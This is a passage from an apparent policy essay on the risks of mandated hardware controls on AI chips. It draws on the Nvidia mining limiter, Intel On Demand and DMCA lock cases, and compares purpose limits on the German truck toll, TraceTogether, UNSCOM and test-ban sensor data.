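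Much of the cost has fallen on American companies, which did not choose the policy. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, run by European residents, and plans to invest €7.8 billion in it. Microsoft has promised to defend its government customers in American courts if necessary. Both were spending money to reassure customers, but only the US government could promise not to take the action those customers feared.

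Nvidia might lose customers faster than Swift has. A bank gains little by leaving Swift unless the banks it deals with leave too, which has protected Swift through three rounds of disconnections. A cloud company in Malaysia could buy Huawei's chips without persuading anyone else to do the same. It would have to rewrite some software and accept slower chips for now, but both drawbacks are likely to shrink as more customers switch.

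## Hardware locks used for commercial advantage

A chip company could misuse a control without any government asking it to. Vipra expects licences on chips to tie customers to their suppliers, much as digital locks on films and software have done. Makers of chips, printers and garage-door openers have tried similar locks, and most eventually gave up or lost in court. No law required these locks, however, and a legal requirement might remove some of the pressures that defeated them.

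### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for gamers. Mining meant calculating vast numbers of hashes (short codes that a computer derives from data), which these cards do quickly. A week before a new card, the RTX 3060, went on sale, Nvidia announced that the card would mine Ethereum at only about half the speed it was capable of. Wuebbling (2021) wrote in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that Nvidia wanted its gaming cards to "end up in the hands of gamers". In the same post, Nvidia announced CMP, a separate line of mining cards that couldn't produce graphics.

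The limiter used Nvidia's driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, to look for signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm and slow the card when it found them. Since users can replace a driver, Nvidia also made the driver, the chip and the card's firmware check one another. Nvidia's Bryan Del Rizzo, quoted by Notebookcheck, called this a "secure handshake" that would prevent anyone from removing the limit. Nvidia said it would not slow cards it had already sold. But it had combined a workload check with a way to degrade the chip in a consumer product, and these are two of the stronger controls that people now propose for AI.

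The limiter also made the mining cards easier to sell. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* compared the best of them, the 90HX, with existing gaming cards. The 90HX calculated 86 million hashes a second on 320 watts, or 0.27 million per watt. The RTX 3080, a gaming card, calculated 98 million on 224 watts, or 0.44 million per watt. AnandTech concluded that the mining cards made financial sense only if they were very cheap, around $600 for the 90HX.

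If Nvidia halved the RTX 3080's speed and its power use stayed the same, the comparison would reverse:

98 / 2 = 49 million hashes a second, and 49 / 224 ≈ 0.22 million per watt.

Nvidia had not limited the RTX 3080 at that point, but it later extended the limiter from the RTX 3060 to other gaming cards, according to Shaver's *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs*. Miners would also struggle to resell a card without graphics to gamers, so fewer used cards would compete with Nvidia's new ones. Gamers had an interest in the limiter too, because they couldn't find cards to buy. Since Nvidia announced the limiter and the mining cards together, dividing the market was part of the plan from the start and wasn't function creep.

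The lock was not very secure. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver containing internal code that removed the limit in some configurations, and had to restore it with a later driver (Laptop Mag, *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*). Some mining programs also worked around it. In October 2022, about 20 months after introducing the limiter, Nvidia removed it in a new driver without saying so in the release notes (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs*, 2022). In a test for PC Gamer, one card's mining speed rose from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second with the new driver (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*).

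Ethereum had stopped using mining on 15 September, so the limiter served little purpose. TechPowerUp suspected that Nvidia wanted to clear unsold cards by making them attractive to miners again. PC Gamer found this implausible because mining was nowhere near profitable even at full speed, and that seems right. Nvidia removed a control once the reason for it had gone, which is mildly encouraging. But keeping the limiter would have earned the company nothing, whereas a licence server for AI chips could still be worth money to its operator long after the smuggling had stopped.

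### Intel On Demand

Intel openly marketed its lock as a way for customers to buy only the features they needed. It introduced the scheme in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon and later renamed it Intel On Demand. Owners of certain Xeon server processors could pay to switch on features already in the chip, mainly accelerators, which are circuits that speed up particular jobs such as compressing or encrypting data.

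After buying a licence, the customer loaded a certificate into permanent memory inside the processor, followed by a signed activation file for the feature. The processor used the certificate to check the file and, if the file was genuine, changed its own configuration. The feature worked once the customer had switched the machine off and on again. Because the permission was stored in the chip, a customer who had bought a feature outright did not need to renew it. Intel therefore could not withdraw the feature by not renewing the permission, as the operator of an expiring licence could.

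The scheme was widely unpopular, according to TechSpot's *Intel has abandoned controversial demand processor technology*, although Intel had claimed that customers wanted it. Intel should perhaps have expected this, because about a decade earlier it had sold a cheap Pentium processor whose owners could buy a code to unlock extra memory and processing features. The reaction was hostile and Intel soon withdrew the offer, according to TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement*, which explains that buyers generally expect to use everything physically present in the hardware they have paid for.

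Intel seems to have ended On Demand quietly. It archived the project's public code in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reported that Intel had also taken down the scheme's web pages and left it out of the newer Xeon 6 processors, and gave unpopularity as the likely reason. Intel's customers could buy server processors from AMD instead, which probably gave their complaints more force, although we don't know how many threatened to leave.

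### A copyright law applied to toner and garage doors

A lock is worth much more to a seller if nobody else may legally open it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it illegal to bypass a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to sell tools for doing so. Congress was worried about "massive piracy" of works that people could copy and send around the world almost instantly. But ordinary devices such as printers contain software that can be copyrighted, and manufacturers soon tried to use section 1201 against competitors who had not pirated anything.

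Lexmark, a printer company, sold discounted toner cartridges to businesses that agreed to use each one once and return it. The printer and a microchip on the cartridge each calculated a code from the microchip's data, and the printer would not work if the codes didn't match. Static Control Components made a replacement microchip that passed this test and sold it to companies that refilled old cartridges. Lexmark sued in December 2002. It argued that the replacement bypassed a lock on two copyrighted programs, one that ran the printer and another that estimated how much toner was left. The trial court agreed and ordered Static Control to stop selling the microchips while the case continued.

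The Sixth Circuit appeals court lifted that order in *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2004). It noted that anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could read and copy the program that ran it, because Lexmark had not protected the code. The lock only stopped people from using the printer with other cartridges. The judges compared this to locking the back door of a house with an unlocked front door. They also found that the toner program, which took up 55 bytes at most, probably wasn't original enough for copyright.

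This reasoning would not help much against a manufacturer that encrypted its program so that buyers could not read it, as the designer of a chip-level control might well do. Judge Merritt, who agreed with the result, wanted a broader rule to prevent companies from winning by "tweaking the facts of this case". Under Merritt's rule, a company would have to show that its competitor had bypassed the lock to pirate a copyrighted work. Otherwise, Merritt warned, car makers could use lock-out chips to control the whole market for spare parts and scare off small competitors with the cost of a lawsuit.

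Chamberlain, which made garage-door openers, had a better security argument. Its remotes sent a different signal each time so that a thief could not record one and replay it. Because a remote could get out of step with the opener, the opener also accepted two signals in a row if they fitted the expected pattern. Skylink's universal remote used this recovery procedure to open the door (Petravicius, *Federal Circuit Addresses Controversial Issue in DMCA*). Chamberlain sued Skylink for bypassing a lock on its copyrighted software. After Chamberlain lost in the trial court, its representative Mark Tone said the decision would make such remotes less secure (Wadsworth, 2003, *Chamberlain Appeals Landmark Technology Ruling*).

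Chamberlain lost again in August 2004 at the Federal Circuit, another appeals court. Jeweler (2004) sets out the court's reasoning in *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering*. Section 1201 prohibits only access that has a "reasonable relationship" to the rights that copyright protects, and people who open their own garage doors don't infringe any copyright. On Chamberlain's reading, any manufacturer could put one copyrighted sentence in a product, protect it with trivial encryption and stop customers from using competing accessories. The court said this would let companies turn their sales into "aftermarket monopolies". It also noted that Chamberlain had never told customers they couldn't use another company's remote.

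Both courts limited section 1201 to the purpose Congress intended, although its wording could have supported the manufacturers. Judges had been more willing to let the FCC extend the wiretap law, partly because the Chevron doctrine then favoured regulators. Lexmark and Chamberlain were private companies seeking an advantage over their competitors, and no regulator supported them.

### Repairs, contracts and a disagreement between courts

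The case with the closest setting to an AI data centre involved StorageTek, which made machines that stored data on thousands of tape cartridges and used a robot arm to fetch the cartridges. A password system called GetKey restricted who could make the machines report their faults. Custom Hardware, an independent repair company, got around it first with a device that guessed the passwords and later with one that imitated a signal from the machine's own management computer. StorageTek sued under section 1201 and persuaded a trial judge to stop the repairs.

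The Federal Circuit's *Storage Technology Corporation v. Custom Hardware Engineering & Consulting, Inc* (2005) overturned that order, with one judge dissenting. Copyright law expressly allows a machine's owner to have it started for maintenance, even though starting it copies software into memory. Getting past GetKey didn't help anyone infringe a copyright, so section 1201 probably didn't apply. According to Leyden's *DMCA excluded from storage tape repair case*, the trial judge then reversed the earlier ruling.

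The victory over StorageTek was limited. The court accepted that reading the fault codes might break StorageTek's contracts with its customers, and observed that StorageTek could have written its licence to forbid outsiders from starting the machines. A chip company that loses its rights under section 1201 might recover many of them through its contracts and licence terms.

Courts also disagree about section 1201. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where Nvidia is based, declined to follow the Chamberlain decision. The case involved a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically and evaded the game's detection software. The court ruled that bypassing an access lock can be illegal even without any link to copyright infringement, but left open how far competition law might limit this. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Says DMCA Anticircumvention Provision Gives New Access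 Prevention Right* (2011) noted that the decision might give device manufacturers new ways to design products for competitive advantage.

Companies are still trying to extend section 1201. Google and Reddit have both used it against SerpApi, which collects Google's search results automatically. A court dismissed Google's claims, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. Another court let Reddit go ahead with all but one of its section 1201 claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Anyone planning to sell a tool for unlocking AI chips would have to consider which court might hear a lawsuit over it.

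### How a required control could tie customers to a seller

Suppose a law went further than the Chip Security Act and required every exported AI chip to prove its identity, renew a licence each month and lock itself if anyone tampered with it. The manufacturer would probably run the licence server, since it put the keys in the chips. It could then restrict the resale of used chips as follows:

1. A cloud company in Malaysia agrees to sell a thousand used chips to another company. The licences name the present owner, so the server won't renew them for the buyer until the manufacturer approves the transfer.
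2. The manufacturer checks whether the buyer is a front for smugglers, as the law intends.
3. The buyer might order new chips if the sale fell through, so the manufacturer profits from making the check slow or expensive.
4. The used chips lose value every month. The manufacturer offers to speed things up if the buyer signs a support contract, or simply doesn't reply.

The tamper rule could do the same for repairs. If an independent technician replaced a faulty part on the circuit board, the chip would detect the change and lock itself, and only the manufacturer's tool could unlock it. The manufacturer could refuse to supply the tool on the grounds that a smuggler could use it too. StorageTek used a password to keep repairers out and had to defend this on copyright grounds, but a chip company would have a plausible security reason.

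A usage report is only as reliable as the software that produces it, so the manufacturer might design its chips to accept only drivers and monitoring programs that it had signed. It could then refuse to sign a competitor's program, arguing that nobody could be sure the program counted operations correctly. Customers who wanted to manage chips from several suppliers with one program might find that it no longer worked on the manufacturer's chips, which they had more of than any other kind.

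Abuse would be hard to prove because the manufacturer could have a good reason to refuse at every step. An employee who turned down a transfer might have honest doubts about the buyer and also know that the sales department hoped for a new order.

### What a legal requirement would add

Defenders of chip controls can reply that a dominant seller doesn't need a law to do any of this. Nvidia's limiter, Intel On Demand and StorageTek's passwords were all the companies' own ideas. Nvidia has since made its location software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, although the Chip Security Act is still before Congress, and its chips already contain the secret keys. If a company would have built the lock anyway, it is unfair to blame the law for all of the harm. The commercial cases are good evidence that sellers are tempted to use locks this way, but they don't show how much a legal requirement would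 increase the temptation or the damage.

A legal requirement would, however, weaken some of the pressures that ended or limited those locks. Intel's customers could choose processors without pay-to-unlock features. If every American AI chip had to carry an expiring licence, customers could still look for a supplier that managed the licence fairly, but they could not buy an American chip without one. Nvidia could remove its mining limiter with one driver update, but a company would have to keep a control required by law, even if the company and all its customers wanted it removed.

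Competitors would also have less legal protection. Skylink won because using its garage remote didn't infringe copyright, despite Chamberlain's concern for security. If chip controls were part of export law, security would be their whole purpose. A company that sold a tool for resetting the tamper lock might be penalized under that law even if no one had copied anything, and it couldn't rely on the Chamberlain or StorageTek decisions.

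American rules on vehicle emissions offer some direct evidence, because they require a technical control and forbid tampering with it. Makers of farm machinery cited these rules as a reason to keep repair tools from farmers. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency wrote to the National Farmers Union that the rules were meant to stop tampering and did not prevent independent repair. Without the requirement, manufacturers would have lacked this excuse for withholding the tools.

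The same law shows how a requirement can protect customers. In 1990, when Congress required car companies to install systems that diagnose faults in emission controls, it also required them to share the necessary repair information with independent garages. The companies could not withhold information they gave their own dealers, and mechanics had to be able to read the system without a device that only the manufacturer sold. These duties did not cover tractors, and the dispute over tractor repair continued.

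A chip law could likewise forbid using the control for commercial advantage. It could require the manufacturer to approve a resale unless the government objected within a set time, and to supply vetted repairers with unlocking tools on the same terms as its own technicians. These duties could leave customers better off than they are now, because the Chip Security Act's limits on Commerce don't stop a manufacturer from using its own locks for profit. But someone would have to complain when a manufacturer broke the rules, and a cloud company waiting for its next delivery of scarce chips may prefer to pay an unfair transfer fee. Merritt similarly feared that small companies would give in to avoid a lawsuit.

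The risk a requirement adds therefore depends heavily on the control. A location check probably adds little, because it can't stop a chip from working and Nvidia's software already collects much the same information. An expiring licence administered by the seller would add considerably more, because no maker of AI chips is known to have imposed one on its customers, and the law would give sellers both the means to restrict chips for commercial advantage and an excuse to do so.

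If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, better evidence could also come from comparing Nvidia's resale and repair terms abroad, where the tracking requirement would apply, with those in the United States. If the terms became stricter abroad than in the United States, the requirement would be an obvious possible cause, although stricter export rules could have the same effect.

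## Monitoring systems with legal limits on their use

Officials can keep to a purpose limitation for years, as the American users of Swift's data seem to have done. Four other monitoring systems help show what this compliance depends on. Germany passed a law restricting how police could use truck toll data, and Singapore passed one for Covid-19 contact tracing data. In Iraq, the United States used a United Nations inspection programme to gather intelligence for itself. The countries behind the nuclear test ban treaty agreed to let tsunami warning centres use data from their sensors.

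### Germany's truck toll

Since 1 January 2005, Germany has charged heavy trucks a distance-based toll on its motorways. A unit in the cab finds the truck's position by satellite and reports the journey over the mobile phone network to the operator, Toll Collect. Roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles to catch drivers who haven't paid. The billing records include each truck's number plate and route, and the enforcement records can include a photograph and the driver's name. Anyone allowed to search these records could reconstruct where a truck had been.

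The law originally let officials use the data only to collect the toll and check that drivers had paid it. In August 2003, before the toll had started, a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of the toll system's data after thieves stole a container truck fitted with a toll unit. The court allowed this by reading the limit narrowly, in light of the criminal procedure code's rules on telecommunications records.

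The federal data protection commissioner suggested a clarification, and in 2004 parliament added this sentence to the law (translated): "Transmission, use or seizure of these data under other legal provisions is not permitted." Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, explained the effect in its legal opinion *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005). General data protection law lets authorities reuse data to prosecute crimes, and the procedure code gives investigators broad powers to demand evidence. The new sentence ruled out both routes, because a specific law normally prevails over a general one.

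Pressure to relax the ban began within a year of the toll's start. On 17 November 2005 two trucks ran over and killed a parking attendant at a truck stop. The police were looking for the drivers of two similar trucks with Dutch number plates, and the toll records might have identified them. The research service thought the ban could raise constitutional doubts if toll data were the only way to solve a killing, but saw too little evidence of that in this case. It still suggested that parliament consider adopting the exceptions in general data protection law.

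In July 2006 somebody murdered an 18-year-old schoolgirl and left her body beside a motorway car park in Kassel. That October the government told parliament that it favoured opening truck toll data to criminal investigators, and perhaps also to police trying to prevent a danger. Its answer, published as Deutscher Bundestag, *Nutzung von LKW-Mautdaten für Fahndungszwecke* (2006), cited both killings. By then the police had arrested a truck driver for the Kassel murder after publishing a composite picture, but they had not identified the two drivers at the truck stop. The ban on investigators using the data may therefore have helped two suspects escape, a serious harm to weigh against the privacy of truck journeys.

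The interior ministry began drafting a law to lift the limit. A civil-liberties group objected that parliament had approved the toll system only on condition that nobody used the data for anything else (Humanistische Union's *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*). The data protection office of the state of Schleswig-Holstein had already warned that a first exception would lead to the complete collapse of the limit. The ministry did not get its law, so this prediction was never tested. Another interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, revived the demand in 2013, also without success.

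Parliament has since allowed some new uses, but not by the police. Before 2023, officials could use toll data for other purposes only after anonymising it. A government bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2023), proposed to let them also use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and number plates but an analyst can still follow one truck from place to place. The bill allowed this only for statistics that help to manage traffic or make roads safer, such as how full truck parking areas are, and required officials to delete or anonymise the data within 120 days. It became law that November. This is function creep by the broad definition, but a mild case that parliament adopted openly.

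From July 2024, the same reform extended the toll to most goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes. The threshold had been 7.5 tonnes, so the limit on how the data can be used now protects many more drivers.

The police ban appears to still be in force in 2026. On its *Data protection* page, Toll Collect tells customers that the law strictly prohibits passing their data to third parties. Parliament amended the toll law again in December 2025, among other things to extend the exemption for zero-emission trucks (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2025). The government's draft of that law also provided for new data transfers, such as lists of blocked toll units, but these are for collecting the toll.

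Deletion rules help a little to limit function creep. In 2006 the government said the roadside checks covered about 10% of toll journeys and the system immediately deleted records showing no violation. But the toll law allowed officials to keep some data for three to six years for operating or checking the system. Investigators knew useful records existed but could not get them, so the wording of the law mattered more here than the system's design.

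The police had other ways of following vehicles, which may have made the ban easier to keep. Opposition MPs who questioned the government in 2006 said police in four German states were already scanning number plates to find cars involved in crimes. A limit on one system may do little for privacy if the police can build another. For someone worried about the toll, though, separate systems are still better than one that records every truck and is open to every investigator.

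### The promise behind TraceTogether

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. People used an app or carried a small token that exchanged Bluetooth signals with other devices nearby and stored a record of each contact. If a user caught the virus, health officials asked for the device and downloaded its records. A companion system, SafeEntry, logged people's visits to shops and other places.

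The privacy policy for TraceTogether, Singapore's contact tracing system, promised that the data would "only be used solely for the purpose of contact tracing", according to MIT Technology Review's *Singapore's police now have access to contact tracing data*. On 4 January 2021, soon after the government had made participation mandatory, an MP asked whether police could use the data too. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, said they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code allowed police to obtain any data for a criminal investigation (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*).

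The police's power came from section 20 of the Code, which lets an officer order someone in writing to hand over material for an investigation. The Code made no exception for contact tracing. Because a privacy policy can't override a statute, the promise had never bound the police. Officials rewrote the policy the same day to mention the Code.

The government seems to have made a mistake rather than carried out a plan. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the project, told parliament that enthusiasm for the technology had left him "blindsided", according to Malay Mail (2021). The government also admitted its error in the digital ministry's statement *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (MDDI, 2021). Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, criticised it for failing to realise that section 20 applied. The police had already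 asked for the data once before the parliamentary debate, for a murder in May 2020, so the promise had failed in practice too.

People who had joined because of the promise couldn't easily leave once participation became mandatory. Foreign neoclouds likewise lost the choice to opt out when Nvidia made its opt-in tracking software compulsory.

In February 2021, less than five weeks after Tan's answer, Parliament passed a law that allowed police to use the data only for seven categories of serious crime, including terrorism, killings, kidnapping, serious sexual assault and drug offences punishable by death. The law therefore did not restore the original promise. Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) barred police from using the Criminal Procedure Code or any other law to get the data for lesser crimes. Its restrictions applied "despite any other written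 law", much like the sentence that Germany had added in 2004.

The bill had several other safeguards:

- A minister could not add crimes to the list by regulation, so any addition would need a new act of parliament.
- Someone who received an unlawful order for the data could refuse it.
- An official who misused the data could face a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison or both.
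- The restrictions covered data that the systems had collected before the law existed.

Some cases were still hard to classify. Two MPs asked what would happen if police obtained the data to investigate a serious crime and prosecutors later reduced the charge to a lesser one. A list of crimes limits the reasons police may obtain data, but it doesn't easily control how they use the data afterwards.

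The law seems to have worked. In April 2022 the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told parliament that the police had not used the data in any investigation since that first request (Shanmugam 2022, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*). The system's design may have helped, because contact records stayed on the device until an infected user handed them over, so the police had no central file of everyone's contacts to search. This was only a light test of the law, though, since the health ministry stopped uploading the data that same month.

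The law also required officials to stop collecting data and delete what they had once a minister decided that Singapore no longer needed the system against Covid-19, but it set no deadline for that decision. In February 2023 the government told people they could uninstall the app and said it had deleted the identifiable data it held for contact tracing. It kept the system ready to restart, and retained users' names and mobile numbers, in case a more dangerous variant appeared. This standby period lasted almost a year and provided the kind of insurance that supporters of chip controls want.

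The minister set the end date at 5 January 2024. By 1 February officials had deleted the contact data except the records from the 2020 murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction. They also deleted the registration details and dismantled the systems behind the app, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). This is a much stronger guarantee than a promise not to switch the old system on again, because a later government that wanted to track people's contacts would have to build and justify a new one.

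### American eavesdropping through UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq had to let UNSCOM's inspectors visit any site without notice and install monitoring equipment. The Council gave them these powers to carry out its resolutions. But UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts from governments, including some from intelligence agencies, and relied on those governments for technical help.

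Iraq hid weapons from the inspectors, who began listening to its radio traffic to find out how. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 in which Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman described the operation. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, suggested using scanners supplied by Israel, and UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved the plan in 1996. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and sent the recordings to Israel, Britain and the United States for decoding. The recordings included warnings that an inspection team was on its way and orders to hide material, but decoding them took too long to help with that day's inspection.

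The security forces that hid the weapons also guarded President Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for information about the weapons would also hear about Saddam's security. In early 1997, while UNSCOM still ran the operation, Ekeus told members of the Security Council that the search for weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

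In March 1998 the United States took over and replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that sent the signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA). American officials said this protected inspectors, whose lives would have been in danger if Iraqis had found the scanners on them. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to get full control of the intelligence. The NSA now decided what UNSCOM received, and it sent only partial transcripts, whereas Israel had provided complete ones. UNSCOM officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect the raw material at NSA headquarters.

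On 2 March, the Post reported a second operation. American intelligence services had allegedly rigged the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras so that it also picked up Iraqi military communications. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, which summarised the story, UNSCOM neither knew of this operation nor benefited from it. The White House acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and said everything it did was to support UNSCOM. It would not comment on whether UNSCOM had known about the operation.

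American officials admitted that the United States had collected Iraqi communications with equipment that UNSCOM had brought in, given UNSCOM what it considered relevant and kept other material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government. They called this extra material a bonus, said it had proved of little value and denied that they had worked with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus, also rejected the charge of spying. But on 6 January the Post had quoted confidants of the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, as saying that he had what he regarded as convincing evidence that inspectors had helped to collect intelligence for use against the regime. The evidence for the camera operation is weaker, since it rests on unnamed officials and documents that the Post did not publish in full.

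The two operations were different kinds of misuse. The radio monitoring resembles authorised extension, because UNSCOM's leaders had approved it and the Americans gradually added a purpose of their own. If the Post was right about the cameras, that operation was hijacking by insiders, because nobody at UNSCOM had agreed to it.

The revelations of January 1999 came after inspections had stopped, but they made it harder for the inspectors to return. Iraq had stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors had left before American and British air strikes that December. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the revelations showed that the accusation was partly true. The Arms Control Association judged at the time that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body at the end of 1999, and inspectors did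 not go back until November 2002. The spying doesn't explain the whole delay, since Iraq had obstructed inspections for years before the spying was reported.

In 1999, a UN panel on Iraq proposed that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible and that officials use monitoring only to carry out Security Council resolutions. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* linked these proposals to the reports of spying. The second proposal mostly restated the existing limit. The first was more useful because it would have reduced the number of inspectors who owed their jobs to a government with its own reasons for wanting the data.

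### Test-ban sensors and tsunami warnings

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear test explosions. To detect them, its member states built a worldwide network that includes seismic stations, which record vibrations in the ground, and hydroacoustic stations, which listen for sound in the ocean. The network also detects earthquakes. The treaty has not entered into force, so a preparatory commission of the states that have signed it oversees the network. The commission and its staff in Vienna are usually known as the CTBTO.

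On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Indonesia caused a tsunami that killed hundreds of thousands of people around the Indian Ocean. Seventy-eight of the network's stations detected the earthquake. Their data went to subscribing member states but not to tsunami warning centres. India, one of the countries worst affected, could not receive the data because it had not signed the treaty.

Member states had discussed scientific and humanitarian uses of the test ban monitoring data for years and agreed on almost none, according to Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning*. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, they approved a trial in less than ten weeks. Some had objected because they read the treaty as allowing the CTBTO to give data only to member states. Others feared that the organisation would turn into a natural disaster service before it had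 finished preparing to monitor nuclear tests. Brazil and Argentina worried that the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, would have even less reason to ratify it if the data flowed continuously anyway.

The states answered these objections with conditions. In their decision of 4 March 2005, which CTBTO (2005) published in full, they noted the view that helping with tsunamis "must not divert or change" the work on verification. They limited the trial to warning organisations that UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recognised. They told the staff to examine the legal basis, costs and confidentiality problems, and report back later that year. Centres in Australia, Hawaii, Japan and Malaysia received data during the trial.

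In November 2006 the member states made the arrangement regular. Each warning centre must sign a contract on the terms of CTBTO's *Standard Agreement on the Provision of Data for Tsunami Warning Purposes* (2007). The centre may use the data only for tsunami warnings and may not pass it on. The agreement ends at once if UNESCO withdraws its approval of the centre, and either side can end it with three months' notice, but the duty of confidentiality continues afterwards. For one group of seismic stations, the host country must also consent. Japan signed the first formal arrangement in August 2008.

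The warnings served a new purpose, so they fit the broad definition of function creep. They don't fit Koops's stricter one, because everyone could see that the use was new and the member states argued about it before agreeing. The states also gave the new use its own purpose limitation, which officials rarely do when they extend a system.

An emergency still changed the member states' minds very quickly. In this case that was good, because the new use could save lives and earthquake readings can do little harm to the countries that share them. But a disaster could also overcome sensible objections to a harmful use, and the member states were lucky that the most urgent request they received was so easy to justify. Their decision made later requests easier to approve. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the CTBTO also shared its radiation readings with other international agencies.

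### Comparing the four limits

| System | Written limit | Who could change it | Technical barrier | Outside oversight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German truck toll | Statute that bars use or seizure under other laws | Parliament | Partial: roadside records showing no violation deleted at once, but billing records kept | Data protection commissioner and courts | Police kept out; traffic statistics added |
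| TraceTogether, to February 2021 | Privacy policy | Government | Partial: contact records stayed on the device until an infected user handed them over | Questions in parliament | Failed, because police powers overrode it |
| TraceTogether, from February 2021 | Statute that overrides other laws | Parliament | The same | Questions in parliament | No further police use reported by April 2022; system dismantled in 2024 |
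| UNSCOM | Security Council resolutions | Security Council | None once the NSA ran the equipment | Security Council, which depended on what UNSCOM and governments told it | Failed |
| Test-ban sensors | Treaty and confidentiality rules | Member states | Staff send data only to approved centres | Member states, UNESCO and some host countries | New use added by consent, with its own limits |

These cases show most clearly that the wording of a legal limit matters. Germany and Singapore both initially stated what the data was for, but ordinary criminal procedure law still gave police a way to obtain it. The original German wording, which allowed use "exclusively" for the toll, would have seemed strong enough to most readers. Both governments fixed the problem by adding that the limit prevailed over other laws. The wiretap law had a related weakness, since its reach grew whenever Congress widened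 other statutes.

The limits that held were also hard to change quietly. Two German interior ministers who wanted toll data had to persuade parliament, and both failed. Singapore's government could not add to the list of serious crimes without another vote. Requiring a vote forces a government to argue for the change in public, which Koops considers the missing step in function creep. It doesn't make a limit permanent, since Singapore's governing party had a large majority and could have passed another law in weeks.

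Who controls the monitoring equipment may matter more than how the legal limits are written. Toll Collect, not the police, runs Germany's toll system under instructions from the federal office for freight transport, and neither the company nor the office investigates murders. In UNSCOM's case, the United States operated the receivers and did the decoding after March 1998, and it was also the country that most wanted the extra intelligence. A better-written mandate would probably not have stopped the NSA from keeping what it heard. To prevent that, UNSCOM would have needed its own equipment and analysts, or a partner with no interest in Saddam's movements.

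Somebody outside the system also had to notice when a limit was failing. In Germany the data protection commissioner noticed, and in Singapore it took an MP's question. Nobody with the power to stop the American operation in Iraq noticed until newspapers reported it, nearly three years after it began. UNSCOM officials had suspicions but could check them only by asking the agency they suspected.

Technical barriers mattered less than we might expect. Nothing in the toll system's design prevented the operator from giving data to the police, yet the legal limit has lasted more than twenty years. TraceTogether's on-device storage probably reduced what police could get, but their one request shows that it didn't block their access. Deleting the data and dismantling the system was the only technical step that fully ruled out later misuse, and officials took it only after they no longer wanted the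 system.

Four cases can't prove much about how often limits hold. If we count the German law, Singapore's statute and the test-ban rules as successes and UNSCOM as a failure, limits held in three of the four. These are well-known cases, not a random sample of monitoring systems, but even a random sample with that result would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the share of limits that hold.

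The limits also faced very different amounts of pressure. Germany's stayed in place despite two killings and a government that wanted to relax it. Singapore's statute governed a system that health officials were already winding down after fourteen months. The test-ban rules protect data that few governments would want to misuse. Germany's highest court had also recognised a constitutional right to control one's personal data in 1983, so the same limit in another country's toll law might not have lasted as long.

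If journalists had not uncovered the American operation in Iraq, the table would probably list UNSCOM as an inspection body that kept to its mandate.

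## Safeguards that could keep chip controls to their purpose

Supporters of chip controls have proposed several ways to stop officials and manufacturers from using the controls for new purposes. Technical proposals include a circuit that nobody can reprogram and a switch that needs keys from several governments, while legal ones include a closed list of purposes and a right to compensation. Each prevents only some kinds of misuse, and most also make the control less useful in an emergency.

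### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

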